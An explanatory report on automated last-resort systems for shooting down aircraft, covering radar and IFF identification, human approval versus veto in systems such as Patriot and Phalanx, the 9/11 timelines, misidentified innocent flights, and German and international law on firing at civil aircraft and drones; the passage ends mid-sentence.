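# Automated last-resort systems for shooting down aircraft: design options, human control and failure risks

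## How air defence systems decide to fire

Air defence means detecting aircraft and missiles, identifying them, and destroying those that threaten people or property below. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces the turn to automation in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Fear of atomic attack then sped up automation and led to SAGE, a computer network for directing the air defence of the United States. Many systems now in service can detect, identify and fire on targets on their own unless a person stops them.

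A last-resort system is meant to destroy an aircraft only when every other way of preventing a catastrophe has failed or is too slow. The standard examples are a missile seconds from impact and a hijacked airliner heading for a city. Whether the system would fire only in such cases depends on every step from the first radar echo to the launch.

### From radar echo to track

In a hypothetical case, a twin-engined cargo jet with two pilots aboard crosses a coastline at 9,000 metres, turns off its planned route, begins to descend and stops answering the radio. A city lies 80 kilometres ahead, and at 220 metres per second the jet will be over it in about six minutes. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's mobile system against aircraft and missiles, is stationed near the city with its radar, launchers and control cabin.

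Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has been involved with Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) divides the process into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means detecting an object and classifying it. Orienting means determining whether it is hostile and whether it is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may fire. Deciding means choosing whether to fire, and acting means launching the missile.

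The radar sends a pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, and the pulse travels out and back, so an echo that returns after time t comes from a distance of ct/2. For the jet at 80 kilometres, the delay is about half a millisecond. The direction of the beam gives bearing and height, and a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching.

A single echo could come from the jet, a flock of birds or a rain cloud. The computer predicts where the object should be on the radar's next scan, and if a new echo appears near that point, it links the two. After a few such matches it has a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, height and presumed identity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), Patriot's radar can track more than 100 potential targets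 and has a range of more than 100 kilometres.

From here on, everyone in the control cabin works from the track without seeing the jet itself. If the computer has attached an echo to the wrong record, or created a record from interference, every later step is based on that mistake. Hawley recounts that in 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 after interference produced a false ballistic missile track.

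### Transponders and IFF

Radar shows operators that something is there, but not what it is. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, quote a sales manager at the French manufacturer Thales who made this point while selling an infrared camera that would help. To identify an aircraft, air defence relies largely on radio equipment in the aircraft itself.

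Civil aircraft carry a transponder, a radio set that replies automatically to a signal from a ground station. The basic reply is a four-digit code assigned to the flight by air traffic control. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. A few have fixed meanings, such as 7500 for a hijacking and 7600 for a failed radio. The transponder also sends the aircraft's altitude. Newer sets add a permanent address for the individual airframe, and many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position without waiting for a signal. The system is used for traffic control and relies on the crew's cooperation, because a pilot can turn the transponder off. An electrical fault can also disable it.

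Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the military counterpart. It sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The exchange uses secret keys, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer does not prove that the aircraft is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong key, and a civilian aircraft has no key.

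The cargo jet's transponder stopped transmitting when the jet turned. The jet also gives no IFF reply, but no civil aircraft would. On this evidence its track is "unknown", and a hijacking and a burnt-out electrical panel would look the same on the screen. Hawley gives people the task of adding context from outside the radar picture. They can call air traffic control or the airline, or a fighter pilot can fly alongside and look through the cockpit window.

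### Decision, launch and abort

The computer now ranks the tracks by the danger they seem to pose and works out which of them an interceptor could reach. The criteria for danger differ between systems. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets and shells, predicts where a rocket will land and holds fire if that is open ground, according to Israeli officials quoted by Watts and Bode. The cargo jet's predicted path runs into the city, but also towards the city's airport.

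An engagement begins when the unit fires a weapon at a track. The people at the console may not have the authority to order it. Army crews operate the Patriot system, but when Hawley wrote, the US Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot. The Congressional Research Service reports that a Patriot launcher can be ready to fire in under nine seconds once the order comes. The interceptor sends data back to the radar station, which helps to guide it. The older type of Patriot missile explodes near its target and throws out fragments. The newer PAC-3 is smaller, strikes the target directly, and switches to its own seeker as it gets close.

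A person can still abort the missile during its brief flight. If the battery fires when the jet is 40 kilometres away and the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, the two close at 1,220 metres per second and meet after 33 seconds. Within that time, news that the pilots have restored their radio must reach the right person, and that person must order the abort.

### Automatic mode, semi-automatic mode, approval and veto

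Patriot can run this chain in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks, sends IFF queries and makes a recommendation to the operators, usually three people. A person then decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages tracks itself unless a person stops it.

The modes describe the machine, while two further terms describe the person's role. Under human approval, also called "human in the loop", the system does not fire until someone says yes. Under human veto, or "human on the loop", it fires unless someone says no in time. The practical difference arises when nobody responds. If the officer responsible for the cargo jet is on the telephone when a decision is due, the battery holds fire under human approval but fires under human veto.

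Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's class of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The two classes differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, according to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023). An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can override.

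A weapon's class depends partly on how its owners choose to run it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who can veto an attack. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, so in practice the drone needed approval to strike.

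Some specialists dislike the "loop" vocabulary altogether. Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks in 2025, objects that it suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. He prefers to speak of the human judgment that authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly distinguish direct control, where a person can override the machine, from indirect control, where people rely on its design and testing to make it perform as they intend. They also cite an American statement to United Nations talks that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommendation exercises little, if any, judgment. Requiring approval therefore does not guarantee judgment, but it still separates these systems from those that can fire without a person acting first.

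American targeting doctrine, which covers far more than air defence, may be moving from human approval towards human supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision that discusses future systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

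### Systems that already have automatic modes

The clearest case for automatic fire is the close-in gun, a ship's last defence. The American Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rapid-fire gun with its own search and tracking radars. It was developed after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles in 1967, which showed navies the danger of fast, low-flying missiles. Watts and Bode describe the Phalanx's automatic cycle. The search radar detects an incoming threat at ten miles, and the software opens a track and assigns it a priority. At five miles the software has confirmed the threat and the fire-control radar locks on. At about two miles the gun opens fire and continues until it has destroyed or disabled the target, then turns to the next one or stops. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the ten miles in about a minute and the last two in about eleven seconds. Crews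 choose the automatic setting when they expect to have too little time to deliberate. For helicopters and fast boats, which are slower than missiles, a later version gives crews a screen so they can identify the target by eye before firing.

Aegis is a combat system that connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. The US Navy first deployed it on a cruiser in the 1980s to counter aircraft, ships and submarines at once, and added defence against ballistic missiles in 2005. It has an automatic mode for use against cruise missiles.

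The Army designed Patriot against high-performance aircraft, but a contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was intended for the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there is hardly any harmless traffic. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where Hawley found the same logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. After upgrades from 1988 onwards let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley accepts that such an engagement is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Army has since stopped using the automatic mode because of friendly-fire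 incidents, though the system retains it.

Watts and Bode catalogue 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: eleven for close-in defence, eleven for wider areas and six against ballistic missiles. The systems differ more in the role of human operators than in speed. Most of the recorded reaction times are short, such as four to six seconds for the Russian Pantsir-S1 and five to eight for the Tor-M1, though China's longer-range HQ-9 takes about 15.

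| System | Targets | Reported division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft, fast boats | Automatic from surveillance to destruction, according to the maker |
| Crotale NG (France) | Aircraft, missiles, drones | Automatic from detection to tracking; the operator has a veto for a limited time |
| Rapier FSC (United Kingdom) | Aircraft, cruise missiles, helicopters, drones | Radar sorts friend from enemy; an operator then engages manually |
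| Iron Dome (Israel) | Rockets, shells, mortar rounds | Automatic and manual modes |
| Arrow (Israel) | Ballistic missiles | Automatic and manual modes; early reports left the moment of firing to officers |
| DRDO system (India) | Ballistic missiles | People would intervene only to abort, according to the developer's chief |

The catalogue is better evidence of how widespread automation is than of what any one system does. Watts and Bode worked from public material, including advertising, and they warn that the systems' real capabilities are often secret and that the rules crews follow when using them are unknown. Advertising a gun as "fully automatic" does not show that any navy uses it in that mode.

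### Missiles, hijacked aircraft and drones

Nearly all of this experience concerns incoming missiles, and it transfers poorly to the other two uses people have in mind for automatic shootdown. A missile has nobody aboard, and there is no peaceful reason for one to be flying at a warship. It is also fast. At 1,500 metres per second, a plausible speed for a short-range ballistic missile, it would cover 80 kilometres in 53 seconds, whereas the cargo jet takes six minutes.

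Defenders have minutes, sometimes hours, to respond to a hijacked or stolen aircraft, but it looks exactly like an ordinary one. The danger lies in the intentions of whoever is flying it, which radar cannot measure. There may be hundreds of passengers aboard, and falling wreckage could kill people on the ground.

Drones pose a third problem because of their numbers and the cost of countering them. They carry no one and most are slow, but a small one may not appear on radar until it is a few kilometres away, and it may arrive with dozens of others. The Congressional Research Service suggests one question for Congress about how far Patriot units now face threats the system was never designed to counter, including low-cost drones, and whether using Patriot this way is worth the expense. Firing at a light aircraft mistaken for a drone kills the pilot, whereas firing at the wrong drone usually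 just wastes an interceptor.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts certain defensive systems from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. The current version dates from 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original. The exempt systems include operator-supervised ones that protect installations and their personnel from "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or too many at a time (DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version already allowed human-supervised systems to defend manned bases and vessels in this way, provided that they did not select people as targets. Such wording clearly covers a salvo of missiles or drones aimed at a base, but it does not obviously cover an airliner full of passengers on its way to a city. The White House has since ordered a review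 of the directive, to be completed within 90 days, according to Just Security.

### The argument for a last-resort automatic system

The case for letting a machine fire without a human decision, but only in extreme cases, rests on five premises. Premise 1 gives the reason for leaving the person out, and the other four support the claim that the system will fire in extreme cases and in no others. Breakdown and abuse need separate premises because an attacker looks for the failure that does the most harm, while a broken part fails regardless of the consequences. The directive's glossary, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, nevertheless lists coding errors and malfunctions together with cyber attacks, jamming and decoys.

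1. **Some attacks leave no time for a human decision.** Between the moment when an attack becomes recognisable and the last moment when a shot would still help, a person cannot judge the situation and act.
2. **The extreme case can be written down in advance.** Its authors can express it as a trigger rule, a set of measurable conditions that must all hold before the system may fire.
3. **Sensors can recognise the extreme case with few enough errors.** The errors are of two kinds: wrongful engagements, in which the system fires at an aircraft that is not attacking, and missed attacks, in which it fails to fire at an aircraft or missile that is.
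4. **The restriction holds when parts fail.** A broken sensor, a software fault or a lost data link does not lead the system to fire outside the rule.
5. **The restriction holds when someone tries to abuse it.** Outsiders cannot provoke a shot by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver false signals so that the system registers something untrue, and insiders cannot loosen the rule or turn the system to another purpose.

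A state facing such attacks has reason to field a system that shoots down aircraft without a human decision, and it can limit its use to extreme cases.

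## What counts as an extreme case

In the argument for a last-resort system, a case is extreme when an attack is under way and nobody has time to decide how to respond. Premise 1 is that such attacks exist. Premise 2 is that someone can describe them in advance precisely enough for a machine to act on the description. Both premises fit missiles much better than hijacked airliners.

### How much time there is

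Warning time runs from first detection to the last moment at which destroying the attacker would still help. The machine and the weapon use part of it:

time for a human decision = warning time − time to form a track − time to prepare the launch − flight time of the interceptor

An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves stays below a radar's horizon until it is close. The radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The formula treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, to allow for the atmosphere bending radio waves slightly downwards. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres, which a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in roughly 92 seconds.

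The Phalanx gun opens fire about eleven seconds before a missile of that speed would hit, leaving about 80 seconds for tracking and any decision. An alert officer could approve one shot in that time. If six missiles arrive together, the officer has about thirteen seconds for each. A single missile flying at 700 metres per second would arrive 39 seconds after crossing the horizon. The time available also depends on the radar's height. Doubling the antenna's height adds only about 25 seconds, but a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the slower missile 13 minutes before impact.

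Short-range ballistic missiles allow somewhat more time. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for its Al Hussein. He allots a Patriot crew 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds to verify it and identify the target, and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, excluding the interceptor's flight. These rough figures assume that other sensors report the launch. A battery relying on its own radar might first detect a missile at 100 kilometres. At 1,500 metres per second, the missile would arrive in 67 seconds, and a 60-second verification would use nearly all of that time.

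Washington, for example, has a restricted zone around it with a radius of 30 nautical miles. An airliner would cover that distance in about seven minutes at 250 knots, or four minutes at 450 knots. A Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft, would need a little under 15 minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Would a Fighter Pilot Shoot Down a Private Airplane?*.

| Threat | Point from which the clock runs | Time to impact |
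|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 700 m/s | Radar horizon, 28 km | 39 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | Radar horizon, 28 km | 92 seconds |
| Al Samoud ballistic missile | Launch | 3–4 minutes |
| Al Hussein ballistic missile | Launch | 6–7 minutes |
| Airliner, 450 knots | 30 nautical miles | 4 minutes |
| Airliner, 250 knots | 30 nautical miles | 7 minutes |
| Cessna 172 | 30 nautical miles | just under 15 minutes |

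A fast airliner at the edge of the zone could reach the target in about the same time as an Al Samoud missile from launch, but the defenders would still have to find out whether anything was wrong on the airliner. If someone noticed the hijacking when it happened, they may have had far more than four minutes' warning.

### What used up the time on 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the American panel that investigated the attacks, reconstructed the morning's events from radar data, tapes and logs. Civil controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The military command centre was the Northeast Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York.

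| Flight | Probable takeover | Civil controllers suspect a hijacking | Military hears of it | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | by 9:21 | 9:34, as "lost" | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no advance notice of the other three. Hijackers controlled American 11 for about 24 minutes before anyone told the air defenders. Lost radio contact was a familiar fault and hijackings were rare, so for much of that time the controller followed his training for a silent aircraft. He called again, tried the emergency frequency and asked the airline to try contacting the plane.

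The first fighters were held back by not knowing where the hijacked aircraft was, rather than by a lack of permission. Boston controllers bypassed the official chain and telephoned the sector directly, and the general in charge told its commander to launch and "get authorities later". The fighters were in the air by 8:53, seven minutes after the crash. The officer directing them had asked where to send them, but nobody could tell him, because the hijackers had switched off the transponder and his colleagues could not find the aircraft on radar.

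American 77 flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes. For just over eight of those minutes, software and poor radar coverage kept its echo off the controllers' screens. When the echo reappeared, they were searching to the west while the aircraft flew east. FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that United 93 had been hijacked. When the FAA's command centre asked about fighters at 9:49, headquarters replied, "Oh, God, I don't know," and it never asked for military help.

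Standing permission to fire would not have enabled fighters to stop the second and third aircraft on 9/11. The 9/11 Commission had evidence that nobody told the military about United 175 until about the moment it struck. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters sent to protect Washington were about 150 miles away, having flown out over the ocean by mistake. This evidence rules out the explanation in The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*, published soon after the attacks, that fighters could not shoot down the two aircraft because only the White House could give the order.

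United 93 is the only flight for which the decision to fire could have mattered. At 9:46 the FAA estimated that it was 29 minutes from Washington, so it would have arrived at about 10:15. Its passengers attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and it crashed six minutes later. If they had not attacked, the sector would have had about eight minutes after the 10:07 call to find and stop the aircraft. Fighters were reaching the city by then, but their controller had told them they had "negative clearance to shoot". Vice-President Cheney's authorisation did not reach the sector until 10:31.

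An automatic battery beside the Pentagon would have had a radar echo to act on. At 9:32, almost six minutes before American 77 hit, controllers at Dulles airport saw an unidentified object moving east at high speed. Controllers at Reagan National asked an unarmed military cargo plane to look, and its pilot reported a Boeing 757. A person with authority to fire and a telephone line to the tower could have decided in that time. Automating the decision would have saved perhaps a minute or two, after people had already lost half an hour.

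A faster system would also have had to work with false reports that morning. At 9:21, 35 minutes after American 11 hit the North Tower, the FAA told the sector that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. Twenty minutes later, Boston controllers named Delta 1989 as a likely hijack because it was the same type of aircraft as the first two hijacked planes and had left from the same airport. Delta 1989 had not been hijacked, and its transponder was on throughout.

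Some airliner cases would leave no time. An aircraft that turns the wrong way just after leaving Reagan National is about a minute from the White House. In that minute, a crew with an engine failure and a hijacked crew might fly the same path, and wreckage from a shootdown would land on the capital. Premise 1 is true in such cases, but that does little to support an automatic shot. For the usual hijacking, the way to gain time is to detect and report it sooner.

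### Writing a trigger rule for an airliner

Germany's parliament tried to define the extreme case in law in 2005. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) lists the conditions under which section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft. The armed forces first had to observe the aircraft and try unsuccessfully to warn and reroute it. They could shoot it down only if forcing it aside, forcing it to land or firing warning shots could not prevent the disaster. The circumstances also had to compel the assumption that someone meant to use the aircraft to kill people, and shooting it down had to be the only way to avert a present danger. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy in the cabinet could give the order.

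A computer can record whether a fighter has fired a warning shot, but it cannot look up what someone intends to do with an aircraft, and the clause about intent is the one that distinguishes an attack from an emergency. American commanders have their own secret criteria for destroying a civil aircraft, according to Smithsonian magazine. The magazine presumes that these combine the type of aircraft, its path and the pilot's behaviour.

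A rule for a machine has to replace the clause about purpose with things that sensors and computers can check. One attempt would let the system fire only if all of these hold:

- The aircraft has left its cleared route, or never had clearance.
- Nobody aboard has answered a radio call for five minutes.
- The transponder is off, or it is sending a code that controllers did not assign.
- On its present course and speed, the aircraft will enter the protected area within three minutes.
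- A fighter has signalled to it and fired warning flares, and it has not turned away.

Every number in the list is a compromise. In three minutes, an aircraft flies 23 kilometres at 250 knots and 42 kilometres at 450. A shorter time gives the crew longer to answer, but the wreckage falls closer to the people the system protects. With a longer time, the system will fire at more aircraft that were about to turn away. The path condition is also weaker than it looks in a city with a central airport. Reagan National is in the middle of Washington's restricted zone, so every flight landing there points towards the protected area.

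The fighter condition protects innocent crews more than any other condition, but it would have kept the system from firing on 11 September, because no fighter reached any of the four aircraft. Without it, the system would have to shoot down an aircraft based only on its course, radio silence and transponder.

None of these measurements shows who is flying. Two minutes before United 93 crashed, another pilot saw it "waving his wings" as the hijackers tried to throw the passengers off balance. Rocking the wings is also the standard way for an intercepted pilot to acknowledge a fighter, so a computer that recognised the movement could have mistaken it for compliance. If the passengers had reached the controls, the aircraft might have stayed on course for Washington, with its radio silent and its transponder off, while they worked out how to fly it. Firing whenever the expected number of lives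 saved exceeds the number lost would not avoid the question of intent, because a government would still have to estimate the probability that the aircraft is attacking.

### Five innocent or harmless flights

In June 2004 a King Air, a small twin-engined turboprop, was taking the governor of Kentucky to Washington for the ceremonies after Ronald Reagan's death. Its transponder had failed soon after take-off. The crew told the controllers, stayed in radio contact and had permission to continue to Reagan National. Nobody passed this on to the officials watching for intruders from a separate centre, who saw an unidentified track heading for the city. Police evacuated the Capitol and the military sent fighters. The aircraft landed normally.

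Based on what the controllers knew, the rule would have blocked a shot, because the crew had clearance and was answering. The air defence officials knew neither fact, and on their screens every condition except the fighter's warning seemed to be met. A computer can only check whether it has received a report that the crew answered, and that afternoon the report had got no further than a desk in another building.

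The Helios Airways flight of 14 August 2005 is a harder case, because good communications would not have helped. The Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with 121 people aboard. Its cabin pressure control was in the wrong setting, and as it climbed, lack of oxygen disabled the pilots. The autopilot flew on to Athens and circled in a holding pattern, but nobody answered the radio. Two Greek F-16s came alongside, and their pilots saw an empty captain's seat and a first officer slumped over the controls. About 25 minutes later they saw a man enter the cockpit, a flight attendant who was trying to save the aircraft. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed into hills north-east of Athens, killing everyone aboard.

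The Helios transponder was working and the aircraft had followed its programmed route, so the rule would probably not have been satisfied, but this was luck. If the aircraft had also had an electrical fault, or if its route had ended over the city, only its altitude would have distinguished it from an attack, and it lost altitude once the engines stopped. The decisive evidence came from two people who looked through a window into the cockpit. Even that evidence was ambiguous, because they saw a stranger take the captain's seat, which could also happen in a hijacking.

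In April 2009 a young Canadian flew a stolen Cessna 172 into the United States and ignored fighters for five hours over four states. Smithsonian magazine reports that F-16s fired flares in front of him and that Wisconsin's governor had the state capitol evacuated when he came within five miles of central Madison, about two minutes away at the Cessna's top speed. He had no clearance, did not answer and ignored the warnings, so if Madison had been a protected area, his flight would have met the rule's conditions or come very close.

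The pilot later told police that he had wanted to die, so an automatic system would have done what he hoped for. Instead, officials used the five hours to identify him from the aircraft's registration, bring in an FBI negotiator and assemble a psychiatric profile, and he landed on a country road in Missouri. An FAA official who monitored the chase said that if he had turned towards Chicago "he would have gotten his wish". A rule could exclude light aircraft on the ground that a lorry full of explosives does more damage, as one security expert told the magazine, but the same FAA official thought that a Cessna carrying 250 pounds of explosives was threat enough. The expert and the official disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, and sensor data cannot resolve that disagreement.

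Eighteen days after the Cessna chase, a retired man from Maine strayed into Washington's restricted zone and did not respond to F-16s calling him on the emergency frequencies. The White House locked down, and the air defence staff braced for an order to fire. A Coast Guard helicopter then flew past with an illuminated board showing a radio frequency, and he called on that frequency. If a rule had treated the fighters' warnings as his last chance to respond, that chance would have passed before the helicopter arrived.

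In August 2018 an airline ground worker at Seattle took off alone in a 76-seat turboprop. He flew for more than an hour, with two F-15s nearby, before he crashed on a thinly populated island and died. Unlike the Helios crew and the two light-aircraft pilots, he talked to controllers almost the whole time. A rule requiring radio silence before firing would have blocked a shot even if he had turned towards the city centre while talking. Dropping that rule to cover his case would remove the main protection for a crew that has left its route in an emergency and is explaining why. Radar also could not have shown that he was alone on board, and under German law that fact would decide whether anyone could lawfully fire.

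### The law on firing at civil aircraft

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. In response, the members of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, adopted Article 3 bis in 1984. The article, in force since 1998, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people on board during an interception. A state may order an intruder to land, and the intruder must comply, but disobedience does not by itself permit the state to fire. Some states have nevertheless fired on suspicion alone, as Peru did in its campaign against drug flights.

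The article ordinarily bars states from firing on civilian aircraft, but it does not change their rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack. A government that shot down a hijacked airliner would rely on that exception and would have to show that it faced an attack. The treaty does not list conditions for deciding when an aircraft that does not respond to radio calls counts as an attack.

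Until September 2001, only the US president could authorise the shooting down of an airliner, according to The Independent. New rules that month allowed two generals to do so as a last resort. Larry Arnold was responsible for the 48 contiguous states and Norton Schwartz for Alaska. Their superior, General Ralph Eberhart, said, "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the President." CNN's *U.S. Military Authorized to Shoot Down Hijacked Commercial Planes* (2001) also reports that a commander could decide only if the president was out of reach or had no time. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld refused to give details because an attacker could exploit them.

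The argument for a last-resort system tends to leave out delegation as an alternative to automation. Delegation shortens the route to a decision and still leaves it to a person, provided that the unit receiving the order can authenticate it. But it does not guarantee speed. Smithsonian magazine reports that at least six federal agencies would have to consult about an intruder near Washington and that none of them was in charge. With a light aircraft at the edge of the zone around Washington, the agencies would have less than 15 minutes. Congress's auditors suggested appointing a lead agency, but the Pentagon refused.

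### The German ruling of 2006

Germany went further than the United States by putting its conditions in a published statute. One reason was an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after the authorities gave him the telephone call he wanted. Six frequent flyers challenged the resulting law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared its section 14(3) void.

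The Court's central argument is that a state that shoots down a hijacked aircraft to save others treats the passengers and crew as objects in a rescue operation. The hijackers have already left these people with no control over what happens to them, and the state then decides on its own whether they live. The constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids a law that permits this.

The Court rejected several arguments in defence of the law. Some defenders claimed that people who board an aircraft accept the risk of a shootdown, which the Court called an "entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers would die anyway. The Court replied that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers would die. It also rejected the claim that captives become part of the weapon. It left open whether citizens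 might have a duty to sacrifice their lives for a state on the verge of destruction, because a hijacking of this kind does not threaten the state's existence. The Court said the state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The Federal Constitutional Court also doubted that anyone could establish the facts in time, and it accepted evidence on this from the pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit and a cabin crew union. The association said that a fighter can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, that its pilot gets only vague information even in perfect weather, and that the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. It feared that the order to fire would come too early. The union added that news has to travel from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board may change within seconds.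 A minister would therefore usually be acting on suspicion.

Better sensors might one day resolve the doubts about the facts, but the dignity argument would apply even if the facts were certain. Anyone who rejects the dignity argument still has to explain how a computer would have information that a minister with fighter jets and a telephone lacks.

The usual philosophical objection to the ruling is that the state does not use the passengers as a means, because their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue and the shot would work equally well if the cabin were empty. On this view, the state treats them no worse than bystanders it endangers in other lawful operations. The Court's reasoning can withstand this objection because it does not depend on whether the passengers are useful. The judges were troubled by a law that disposes of innocent people who cannot influence the outcome. A harder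 objection is that the people in the target building are just as innocent and helpless. The answer depends on whether it is a graver wrong for a state to kill than to fail to prevent a killing, and the ruling presupposes that it is.

In 2007, Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said he would order a shootdown in an emergency despite the ruling. The Court had left open whether a minister who gave such an order would be guilty of a crime. A minister who breaks the law in a crisis can answer for it afterwards, and a court can weigh what he knew. That leeway does not extend to an automated system, because a government that programs one to shoot down airliners under stated conditions has authorised shootdowns in general and in advance, which is what the Court struck down.

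The Court also objected to the procedure. The constitution requires the whole cabinet to decide on deploying the armed forces in a disaster affecting more than one federal state. The law let a single minister decide when time was short, which would have been nearly always. The judges held that urgency could not justify leaving out the cabinet. This conflicts with Premise 1, in which lack of time is a justification.

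The Federal Constitutional Court saw no such objection to shooting at an unmanned aircraft, or at one carrying only attackers. It reasoned that people who mean no harm can easily show this by turning away or landing, so they are responsible for any remaining doubt. This assumes that they are conscious and understand the warning, which was not true of the Helios crew. The Court still struck down the whole section, because parliament had lacked the power to pass it. In 2012 the Court's two senates jointly relaxed the ban on using military weapons inside Germany for disasters of catastrophic scale, but the protection for innocent people on board remained.

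### German law on drones since 2025

Parliament has since used the exception for unmanned aircraft. The federal government's bill to amend the Aviation Security Act lets the armed forces use weapons, jammers and similar means against drones to prevent an especially grave accident (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2025). The Bundestag passed it on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026), without changing the text (Bundestag, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). The upper house let it through in March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

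The 2025 bill could set a looser rule than the 2005 law because it covers aircraft with nobody on board. The 2005 law stated in its text that force had to be the only means of averting the danger and that the aircraft had to threaten human lives. In the new bill, the German government put the "only means" condition in the explanatory memorandum and widened the threat to include attacks on critical installations such as gas terminals. The new section itself requires only that the forces act to prevent an especially grave accident and choose proportionate measures. They no longer have to try warning and rerouting first. The government also wanted faster decisions, so for a disaster within one federal state, the bill moves the decision to deploy from the defence minister in person to the defence ministry, which can delegate it. The interior ministry only has to be informed.

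The law does not mention automatic fire, but the debate around it shows how a definition of the extreme case comes under pressure to widen when the threat becomes common and the target carries no one. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025, according to *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), a motion in which the opposition Greens complain that the new powers still cover only exceptional situations. By September 2026 the interior minister was planning to let operators of critical infrastructure act against drones as well, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Drohnen-Vorfall in Leipzig/Halle* (2026). Lower Saxony's interior minister opposes a blanket permission for companies to use their own drones to bring others down, dpa-AFX's *Innenministerin Behrens sieht private Abwehrdrohnen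 kritisch* (2026) reports.

The plan followed an attack at Leipzig/Halle airport in early August 2026. A drone carrying military explosive struck the wing of a Ukrainian Antonov transport aircraft, above where the fuel tanks usually are, but did not explode. This was an extreme case by any of these definitions, and because the drone had no one on board, the state could have shot it down without endangering any occupants. But von Notz and colleagues point out that the airport's sensors had not detected it.

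## Telling an attacker from an innocent aircraft

A trigger rule can use only the information that sensors and databases supply. Premise 3 is that this information is enough to recognise the extreme case with an acceptably low error rate. The acceptable rate depends partly on how rare attacks are. But some measurements cannot distinguish an attacker from an innocent aircraft, however often the system repeats them.

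A measurement helps only if it turns up more often with attackers than with innocent aircraft, or less often. A ratio expresses its strength:

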